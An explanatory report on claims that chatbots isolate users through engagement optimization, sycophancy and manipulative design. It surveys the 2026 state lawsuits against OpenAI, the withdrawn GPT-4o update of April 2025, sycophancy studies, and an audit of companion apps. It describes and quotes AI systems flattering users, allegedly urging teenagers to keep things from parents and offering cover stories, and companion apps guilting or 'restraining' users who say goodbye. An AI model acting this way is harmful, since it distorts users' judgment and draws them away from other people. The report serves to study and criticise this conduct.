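# Engagement optimization, sycophancy and manipulative design as causes of isolation among chatbot users

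## The claim that chatbots are built in ways that isolate their users

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. General assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer questions and help with work, though many people also talk to them about their lives. Companies sell companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, as a friend, partner or confidant. Critics of both kinds argue that the makers gain from users' approval and continued use, that this shapes how the chatbots talk, and that some users see less of family and friends as a result. US state governments now make versions of this argument in court.

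*Engagement* is how much and how often people use a product, which companies measure by time spent, messages sent or daily returns. *Engagement optimization* means designing or training a product to raise those numbers. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. A *dark pattern* is a design that steers users into something they did not intend, to the company's benefit, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. *Isolation* is a loss of contact with other people, while *loneliness* is the feeling of lacking such contact. Someone can be lonely in a crowded household, or drop most of their friends for a chatbot and report feeling fine, so evidence that chatbots ease loneliness does not by itself show that they don't isolate people.

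### The lawsuits

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that ChatGPT "mimics supportive human empathy to supplant human relationships", taking the place of a friend, an ally or even a romantic partner. Florida says OpenAI did this on purpose, because longer conversations supply it with training data and draw users into more expensive subscriptions. The state believes several features serve this purpose: ChatGPT seldom tells users no, uses the first person and the language of emotion, and suggests further directions for the conversation. Since 2024 it has also had a memory feature, on by default, that draws on what a user typed in earlier conversations.

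Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It pleads everything else, including what OpenAI meant its design to do, "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for allegations that a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

The research that Florida cites is uneven. A *Washington Post* review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations found that the chatbot told users yes about ten times as often as no, but the count doesn't distinguish flattery from the many cases where yes was the right answer. A survey by Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, is more relevant to isolation. It found that a third of adolescent users had chosen to discuss something important with an AI instead of a person, though it counts a teenager who did so once the same as one who does so every night. Florida also cites a four-week MIT Media Lab trial in which heavier users of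 ChatGPT were lonelier and socialized less, but heavier use could have been either a cause or a result of their isolation.

One case in the complaint shows nearly all of the alleged pattern. Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school, spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had broken modern cryptography. According to Florida, ChatGPT told him he would need a paid plan to work out the theory, and he bought one immediately. It also offered him cover stories for relatives who might not be ready to understand his genius. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. The logs establish that such a conversation can happen, but not how common it is.

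Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* that the states accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence, and want financial penalties and changes to its safety practices. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of posing as a "fake friend" in a statement quoted in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, share the same counsel and filed complaints with large identical passages, so the eight suits do not represent eight separate investigations that reached the same result.

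Arizona makes the allegation that bears most directly on isolation. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the state's claim that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times "discourages them from sharing that information with parents, authorities or friends". Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* lists parents, family or friends instead. Both versions concern confiding, which is narrower than contact, since a teenager can keep a secret from her parents and still eat dinner with them every evening. How often this happens also matters, because a handful of such replies among many millions would be a safety failure, while a regular pattern would suggest that something in the training produces it.

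The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) made the isolation claim most directly in November 2025, when it announced suits by seven private plaintiffs alleging that GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, "isolated people from their human relationships". Texas and California later sued OpenAI on other grounds. Texas's suit, filed in October 2026, alleges that the chatbot is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California's suit, filed the following month, accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

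Lawsuits over companion apps came earlier. Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) identifies the suit as the first chatbot-harm case by a state. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that Kentucky alleges, among other things, that the company failed to disclose that its characters could assure children they were real. Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended chats before the suit.

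OpenAI gave its fullest reply after the October suits, when it told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. It also said that ChatGPT shows break reminders during long sessions, that under-18s need a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers has extra safeguards. In its earlier response to Florida, the company listed an age-prediction tool and parental controls, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). When a group of states opened a joint investigation, OpenAI said its safeguards direct minors and people in difficulty to "trusted human contacts", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

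That last point directly answers the isolation charge, if the safeguards work as OpenAI describes them. The usage figures are a weaker answer, because an average of 15 minutes is compatible with a small group who spend hours a day, and those are the users the states are worried about. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also use it as a confidant.

No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT isolates its users, or whether OpenAI designed it to. Courts may never need to, because these are largely consumer-protection cases. A state could win by proving that OpenAI misled parents about safety, without proving that ChatGPT isolated anyone.

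### Four causal steps

Behind the legal language is a causal argument with four steps.

1. A company rewards approval or use. It trains the model on users' ratings, say, or keeps whichever version people use more.
2. The model learns to flatter the user, or to cling when the user tries to leave.
3. The user trusts the chatbot more and returns to it more often.
4. The user sees other people less, or confides in them less.

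Each step in this argument can be true while the next is false. A company can optimize for good ratings and get a model that is clear and quick rather than flattering. Users may find flattery tiresome and leave. A person who spends an hour every evening with a chatbot may be taking that hour from television. The last step of the isolation claim requires *exclusive reliance*, which means turning to a chatbot in place of other people.

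Chatbot use can reduce contact with other people in more than one way. Most obviously, it can take up time that would otherwise be spent with them. It can also change what users expect of others. The psychologist Anne Maheux, whom the Florida Attorney General's Office cites, warns that young people who get used to an agreeable chatbot may come to believe that friends, partners and parents should never disagree with them either. Arizona alleges a third route, in which the chatbot advises the user not to tell anyone. That could do damage in a single conversation, without any build-up of trust or habit. Isolation can also lead to heavy use, because people who have already lost touch with friends have more reason to talk to a chatbot. A survey taken at one moment will find these people both isolated and using it heavily.

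Researchers have mostly studied the steps one at a time. OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 describes how training on approval produces flattery. A 2026 study in *Science* tested how flattery affects people's dealings with others. A Harvard Business School team recorded how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, and several trials have measured loneliness and human contact over weeks.

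### How chatbot companies earn money

The first step assumes that companies gain from approval and use. Often they do, but how much depends on what they sell.

Companies that make general assistants mainly sell subscriptions. ChatGPT has a limited free version, and higher paid tiers come with more computing power. Companion apps commonly offer basic chat for free and charge for extras such as voice calls, a longer memory or a romantic mode. Some also sell virtual currency, gifts or outfits for the character. Advertising is a third source of revenue. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users in 2026, and told the Associated Press that it had "disallowed advertising that targets kids".

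Advertising most directly rewards companies for the time users spend, because each extra minute is another chance to show an ad. In-app purchases reward companies for users' attachment, since people buy gifts for a character they care about. Under a flat monthly fee, heavy use reduces profit. The company pays for the computing power behind every reply, and replies in long conversations cost more because the model has more earlier text to process. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company half a cent. The company keeps $15 if the subscriber receives a thousand replies, but loses $5 if the subscriber receives five thousand. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it far more than the company had expected.

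A company that charges a flat fee would therefore like its subscribers to renew every month without writing too much, just as a gym profits from members who rarely come. It has more reason to care whether people return than how long they stay. In practice, renewal and use are hard to separate, because people who never open an app tend to cancel it.

Florida's theory partly resolves this difficulty. Heavy use can push someone on a free or cheap plan into a more expensive one, as it did with Brooks. The Florida Attorney General's Office adds two less direct gains, training data and market value. By the office's figures, OpenAI's valuation rose from about $17 billion to over $850 billion in less than four years, and a company whose value depends on growth can rationally pay for use that loses money today. Bird made a similar point about rivalry when she accused technology companies of racing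 "to have the most users" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). So there is a motive to increase use, but it varies by company and plan and is not in itself evidence of what any company did.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that chatbots isolate their users can mean quite different things by it, and the differences matter for what should be done.

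Florida alleges that OpenAI deliberately built ChatGPT "to keep users hooked into conversations by any means". Even that would not show that OpenAI intended to isolate users, because a company can want people to use its product for longer without caring what that use displaces, such as dinner with friends.

Another version of the claim treats flattery and clinging as unintended products of training. Its best-known statement is a December 2025 letter from a bipartisan coalition of 42 attorneys general to OpenAI, Character.AI's maker, Replika and ten others. They wrote that relying too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a model more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer" (Attorneys General, 2025). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, signed the letter, as did those of Iowa, Arkansas, Idaho and West Virginia. Six months later, Uthmeier's office was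 calling the same behavior purposeful. The two positions are compatible if a company discovers the flaw, sees that it helps business and leaves it in, so when managers learned of the problem may matter more than what they first intended. The attorneys general apply the term "dark pattern" to sycophancy whether or not anyone planned it, so their use of the term does not settle the question of intent. They do address motive in their proposed remedy, which asks companies to separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety.

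In the remaining version, companies are meeting a demand from some people for a listener that is always available and never critical. On this view, the isolation mostly came before the chatbot use. Altman has defended the technology in general on related grounds, telling *Politico* that the world should accept some bad outcomes for the sake of its benefits and people's agency. Bird quoted that remark against him when she announced Iowa's suit.

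Most of the evidence that would distinguish deliberate design from the other explanations is inside the companies. The useful documents would show how teams' success was measured, and what managers knew when they chose between versions after an A/B test, a trial that gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. It would be strong evidence of deliberate design if a company released a clingier version after staff had written in a memo that it kept people online longer. Plaintiffs can demand such records in a lawsuit, which is one reason the state cases could matter to researchers regardless of who wins.

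Outsiders can test the training explanation. If ratings produce flattery, it should also appear in models whose makers earn nothing from time spent chatting. It should also increase with the weight given to ratings in training, regardless of what the staff wanted.

To test the demand explanation, researchers could offer users a blunt chatbot and a flattering one, see which they pick, and ask a month later whether they are glad of the choice. They would also need to randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and others to go without, then count how often each group sees friends. If the chatbot users see their friends less, the chatbot has isolated them, even though it gave them what they asked for. If the groups do not differ, the users' isolation probably came before their chatbot use.

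## How training on user approval produces flattery, and what flattery does to relationships

A chatbot begins as a base model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The developer then trains it to imitate examples of good answers. The next stage, reinforcement learning, is where users' approval can influence the training. The model writes replies to a prompt, and the developer's software scores them and adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce replies like the high-scoring ones.

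Developers call each kind of score a *reward signal* and use several at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the signals the company uses, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine which reply scores highest overall when the signals conflict.

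In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she shouted at her brother over a family dinner and thinks he owes her an apology. The chatbot could candidly ask how the evening looked to him, or flatter her by praising her for standing up for herself. In training, the developer scores replies with a weight of 0.3 on user approval and 0.7 on the primary signal, which stands for everything else the developer wants from a good answer.

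| Reply | Primary signal | User approval | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

On the primary signal alone, the candid reply scores much higher. With approval added, the flattering reply scores 0.01 higher, and training pushes the model toward it. The flattering reply overtakes the candid one at an approval weight of about 0.29. At 0.25 the candid reply still scores higher, 0.70 to 0.675, so a developer who raises the weight by a few hundredths can unintentionally produce a model that flatters users.

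The example depends on people rating flattery highly, which they often do. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of chatbots' romantic advice, describes how Sharma and colleagues analyzed the ratings that developers use in training. In that earlier analysis, human raters frequently preferred a sycophantic reply to a truthful correction, and so did models trained on their ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

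OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company, the new version not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. It is less sure about memory, which worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases but, as far as it could tell, did not increase sycophancy broadly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*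 (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated tests of the model's behavior looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users in its A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though several were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

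By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model's behavior was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began fully restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, block releases over bad behavior even when the A/B results look good, give testers' impressions more weight, and sometimes try new models on volunteers first.

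OpenAI's explanation is the best public evidence that training on approval produces flattery, and the company had little reason to invent the fault. But OpenAI described the explanation as an early assessment and reported no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. A later *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gave a firmer account. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and reported that OpenAI's teams had traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

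According to the same investigation, the version that OpenAI went back to, a late March update known inside the company as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman admitted at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, but GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. So the signal added in April can't fully explain the flattery. Other feedback may have contributed earlier, since OpenAI said in its first statement that it regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models.

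### Whether OpenAI also aimed at use

User approval and time spent are different measures. Someone can give a recipe a thumbs-up and close the app, or argue with ChatGPT for an hour without liking any of its replies. The April episode therefore doesn't by itself support the allegation in the state lawsuits that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep people talking.

OpenAI wrote in its account of the update that it looks at "usage patterns" as well as ratings in its A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. Engineers had produced many candidates for the update and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in the A/B tests users preferred the replies of one candidate, called HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. The team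 responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released it.

None of this shows that OpenAI used return visits as a reward signal. The company seems to have used them after training, to choose among finished models. That can have a similar effect, because choosing the model people return to most also selects for whatever trait brings them back, whether that is better code or more flattery.

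OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) denies that the company measures success by time spent or clicks, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Both statements can be true. But a person who checks one fact every morning and a person who confides in ChatGPT every night both count as daily users, so OpenAI can't tell from a rising return rate which kind of user it is gaining.

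The company's interest in daily use had, if anything, grown by October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year, so use was plainly a business target by then. But daily users can increase because new customers join as well as because existing ones visit more often, and the reporting does not show that managers chose HH in April because it was clingy. They chose it despite a warning that it was clingy, and withdrew it within days when users complained.

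### How common flattery is

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users found GPT-5 cold and protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026) reports that the model was still OpenAI's highest-scoring for sycophancy at that point.

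Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still choosing GPT-4o on a given day. Most users weren't paying, however, and so could not have chosen it. Developers could still reach the model through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software connect to it. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that OpenAI was about to shut off the earliest API version too, and that devotees were asking the company to publish the model so that they could run it themselves.

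GPT-4o was an extreme case of a widespread tendency. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models for *social sycophancy*, which means affirming the user's actions, views or self-image, as distinct from agreeing with a factual claim. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

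The team gave the models 11,587 prompts in three sets. To count how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, the team used another language model, which they checked against human raters. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher. The researchers plot this as a difference from the human figure, so it appears to mean percentage points, which would put the models near 87%.
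- On 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers had picked only posts where the community blamed the poster, so the human rate of zero follows from the selection.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

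Seven of the 11 models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Their makers earn nothing from the time people spend with a downloaded copy, so a wish to prolong conversations probably doesn't explain all of this flattery. Training on people's ratings is a more plausible explanation, though the study did not compare training methods.

Newer models seem to flatter less, by their makers' measurements. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report, cites OpenAI figures showing that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5 in targeted tests. Early measurements of live use showed drops of 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a rule that the model, released in September 2026, should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". The company reports that Astra did better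 than its predecessor in difficult test conversations about emotional reliance with users under 18, but cautions that such tests can't show how often problems occur in ordinary use.

The most detailed figures from ordinary use come from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), published by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. The sample was about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, and users asked for personal guidance in roughly 38,000 of them. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. It often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It also read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when users asked it to. About 1,100 conversations in the sample, or fewer than one in 500, therefore contained sycophantic advice about a relationship. Even at that rate,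 a chatbot with millions of users gives such advice many times.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not, and people pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic used these patterns to build training exercises. It then tested its next model, Opus 4.7, by having it continue real conversations that had already turned sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as the model before it. Other parts of the training changed at the same time, so Anthropic does not credit the exercises with the whole improvement.

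Outside researchers have trouble checking such numbers because much research uses models' APIs, while most people use the public apps. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested models with the same 1,000 Reddit posts through both and found different amounts of flattery. Training against flattery is also risky. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model that has learned to push back may start criticizing users who did nothing wrong.

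### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

Cheng's team also ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants, to see how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. They then read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or criticized it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in eight rounds of live chat with either a sycophantic model or a candid one. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

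Participants then rated, on scales of one to seven, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. Those who got flattering advice rated themselves more in the right than those who got candid advice, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, by 28%, 21% and 10%.

The effects were weakest in the live chats, the most realistic of the three experiments. In those chats, willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale, compared with nearly a point and a half in the first experiment. People probably have firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, so eight rounds of chat change those views less.

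The participants' letters to the other person in the dispute support their ratings. Of those who had received candid advice, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so participants who read them may have seen less reason to apologize.

Yet participants liked the flattering advice better. They rated its quality 9 to 15% higher, trusted the model's competence and integrity more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was more objective.

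Cheng and colleagues tried two obvious remedies. They varied the style of the advice between warm and human-like and neutral and machine-like, and they told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Neither change significantly altered the effect of flattery on people's judgment or their willingness to make amends. Participants trusted advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. A label telling users they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to help.

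A warm style may still matter indirectly. *Sweet Talkers* cites 2026 research in which models trained to be warm and empathic became more sycophantic. Even if a friendly tone does little harm to a user's judgment when the advice is sound, training a model to be friendly makes sound advice less likely.

### From a quarrel to isolation

These results suggest another way a chatbot could reduce its user's contact with other people, without taking up much time or advising secrecy. After a quarrel with her brother, a woman who feels sure she was right doesn't call him, he doesn't call her, and after a few such quarrels she has fewer people to see. Myra Cheng, who led the study, told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations.

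Each participant in the experiments had a single exposure and reported their intentions immediately afterward. The researchers did not check whether the letters led to apologies or whether the friendships were any worse a month later. All the participants lived in the United States. In comments published in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily* (2026), Mikel Galar, a computer scientist at the Public University of Navarra, called the evidence solid but wanted the experiments repeated with more diverse people and in more settings.

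The researchers compared a flattering AI with a candid one rather than with no AI. Some of the gap may come from candid advice making people more contrite than they would have been alone. If so, the percentages overstate the damage done by flattery. The researchers had looked into neutral replies, but participants often read those as approval. In the live chats, no one had ruled on who was at fault. Some participants were presumably in the right, and for them a weaker urge to apologize may be no loss.

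The study's title uses the word "dependence", which the study measured as people's stated willingness to return with similar questions. That falls far short of exclusive reliance, since a person can consult a chatbot again and still ring a friend. Cheng and colleagues raise the possibility that repeated use displaces human relationships, but leave it to future research. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of the people seeking guidance mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources, but the company could not tell whom the rest would have asked if Claude had not been available.

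Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the study in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026. Meng accepted the main result and called sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference", but questioned the human baseline. In passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng pointed out that online comments may be a poor guide to how people talk face to face, where they flatter one another too. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic, and that fewer people might then use it.

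Cheng's team answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right standard of comparison depends on the AI's role. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the dispute because users often treat chatbots as neutral outsiders. Judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. The team conceded that people close to the advice-seeker might respond differently, and left open whether this would widen or narrow the gap between humans and AI.

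Close friends are the relevant comparison for isolation, because they are the people a chatbot might replace. If they side with the user as readily as a chatbot does, someone who confides in the chatbot instead loses their company but not much candor. However, a friend may know the brother the user has fallen out with, and will hear about it if the two are still not speaking at Christmas.

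## What companion apps say when users try to leave

A chatbot that never flattered anyone could still keep people from their friends by making conversations hard to end. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, examines how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. It combines a count of how often people say goodbye to chatbots, an audit of six apps and three experiments. The study deliberately excludes general assistants, so its results are only indirect evidence about ChatGPT, the product at issue in most of the state lawsuits.

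### How often users say goodbye

People close most apps without saying goodbye. To find out whether they do the same with chatbots, the researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. The figure was 11.8% in 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment, in which people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day.

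Goodbyes were more common in long conversations, and more than half of the longest ones contained one. This is partly because a long conversation has more words that could match the list of goodbyes. People who are absorbed in a conversation may also feel they should end it politely. If so, replies that urge people to stay would mostly reach the heaviest users. In most conversations, the user stops typing without a goodbye for the app to answer.

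### The audit of six apps

The audit covered five commercial companion apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai) and Flourish, whose maker is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as to profit. The researchers expected Flourish to let users leave and included it as a contrast.

GPT-4o played the user and chatted casually with a companion for four pairs of messages. The researchers then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", chosen at random from a prepared list, and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, using a new account or conversation each time so that the app's memory of earlier chats would not affect the result. The paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but these were simulated farewells sent to real apps.

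Two of the authors read the replies, drew up six categories of what they call emotional manipulation, and sorted the replies into them.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Makes the user feel they are leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
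| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | An offer to show the user a selfie | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Speaks as if the user needs permission to go | "No, you're not going", after grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | Another question about the film they were discussing (an invented example) | 3% |

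The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of the goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish gave none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the five commercial apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated".

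The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they had also devised the categories, and other people might draw the line between manipulation and politeness elsewhere. "You're leaving already?", for example, counts as a "premature exit" tactic, but a good host might say the same. Premature exit was the most common tactic, and without it the rate of manipulative replies for the five commercial apps falls to roughly a quarter. That is still a lot of replies in which an app claims to be hurt, demands an answer or refuses to let the user go.

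### Did the companies write these messages?

De Freitas and colleagues suspected that companies might build in such messages because the apps earn more when people stay. They note that the tactics appeared after only four exchanges, which suggests that the apps use them by default. That seems right, but default behavior can arise without anyone having written it.

A developer could instruct a companion to protest when the user leaves. A company could also end up with a clingy companion by training its model on engagement or keeping whichever version people used most, much as OpenAI ended up with a flattering GPT-4o. Or the model could have learned this from fiction and online role-play, where lovers beg each other to stay and writers put gestures such as grabbing an arm between asterisks, a convention the coercive reply in the audit also follows.

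The role-play explanation is most plausible for apps that offer a very large number of characters. PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million, and Character.AI has millions of user-created ones. On these apps and on Talkie, the researchers picked popular characters from the screen at random. A character written as possessive would naturally object when a user leaves, so the rates for these apps partly reflect which characters people like. The company still decides what its characters may say, but allowing such a line is a different failing from scripting it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open both how the behavior arises and whether designers know how common it is.

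The apps' sources of revenue don't clearly explain the differences in their rates either. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates, both carry ads, but so does Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps.

Flourish shows that a companion app can answer 200 goodbyes without once trying to keep the user from leaving, so other companies can't easily argue that the problem comes with the technology. (A true rate of up to about 1.5% could still produce no such attempts in 200 trials.) It is much weaker evidence about motive, because Flourish differs from the character apps in purpose and design as well as revenue. Replika is a closer match, since it also offers a single supportive companion. It tried to keep the user from leaving in 31% of cases, and it sold paid extras that Flourish lacked. But comparing two apps can't show which of their many differences is responsible.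 Finding out would require training the same companion with and without a reward for engagement.

### What the messages do to people who receive them

In the main experiment, 1,161 people each spent 15 minutes talking to Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. They then saw a notice that their required time was over, with a request to send a goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then end the conversation with a button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

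All five messages kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The most effective was a fear-of-missing-out hook, in which Jessie said she wanted "to say one more thing" before the user left. People who received it sent an average of 3.60 further messages and stayed 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds for the neutral farewell.

According to the paper's abstract, manipulative farewells increase engagement "by up to 14×". That figure refers to messages: people who received the hook sent nearly 16 times as many as the neutral group, an increase of more than 14 times the neutral figure. They also stayed about six times as long, which amounted to 82 extra seconds. The multiples are large partly because the baseline is so low, as "Goodbye and take care" gives people nothing to answer, while "one more thing" practically obliges them to ask what it is.

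The researchers also asked participants how they had felt when Jessie replied. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of these effects. Participants rated their feelings after the chat ended, so the ratings may partly reflect the rest of the conversation.

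To see what people were doing in the extra time, two researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered a manipulative farewell. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely. One person, after Jessie had tried to restrain them, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". Others were blunter, and one reply was "Are you threatening me?" In the conversations they read from the hook group, every participant showed curiosity and only 4% reacted negatively.

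The participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, not because they wanted to leave. Someone who needed to go would probably be harder to delay. But a real user may care about the companion and be easier to delay than paid participants, who have little reason to linger with a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier.

The team tested one version of that idea in a further experiment with 1,160 people, who talked to the companion for either five or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The hook worked equally well in both groups, so it seems to work without much of a relationship. But comparing five minutes with 15 provides little evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

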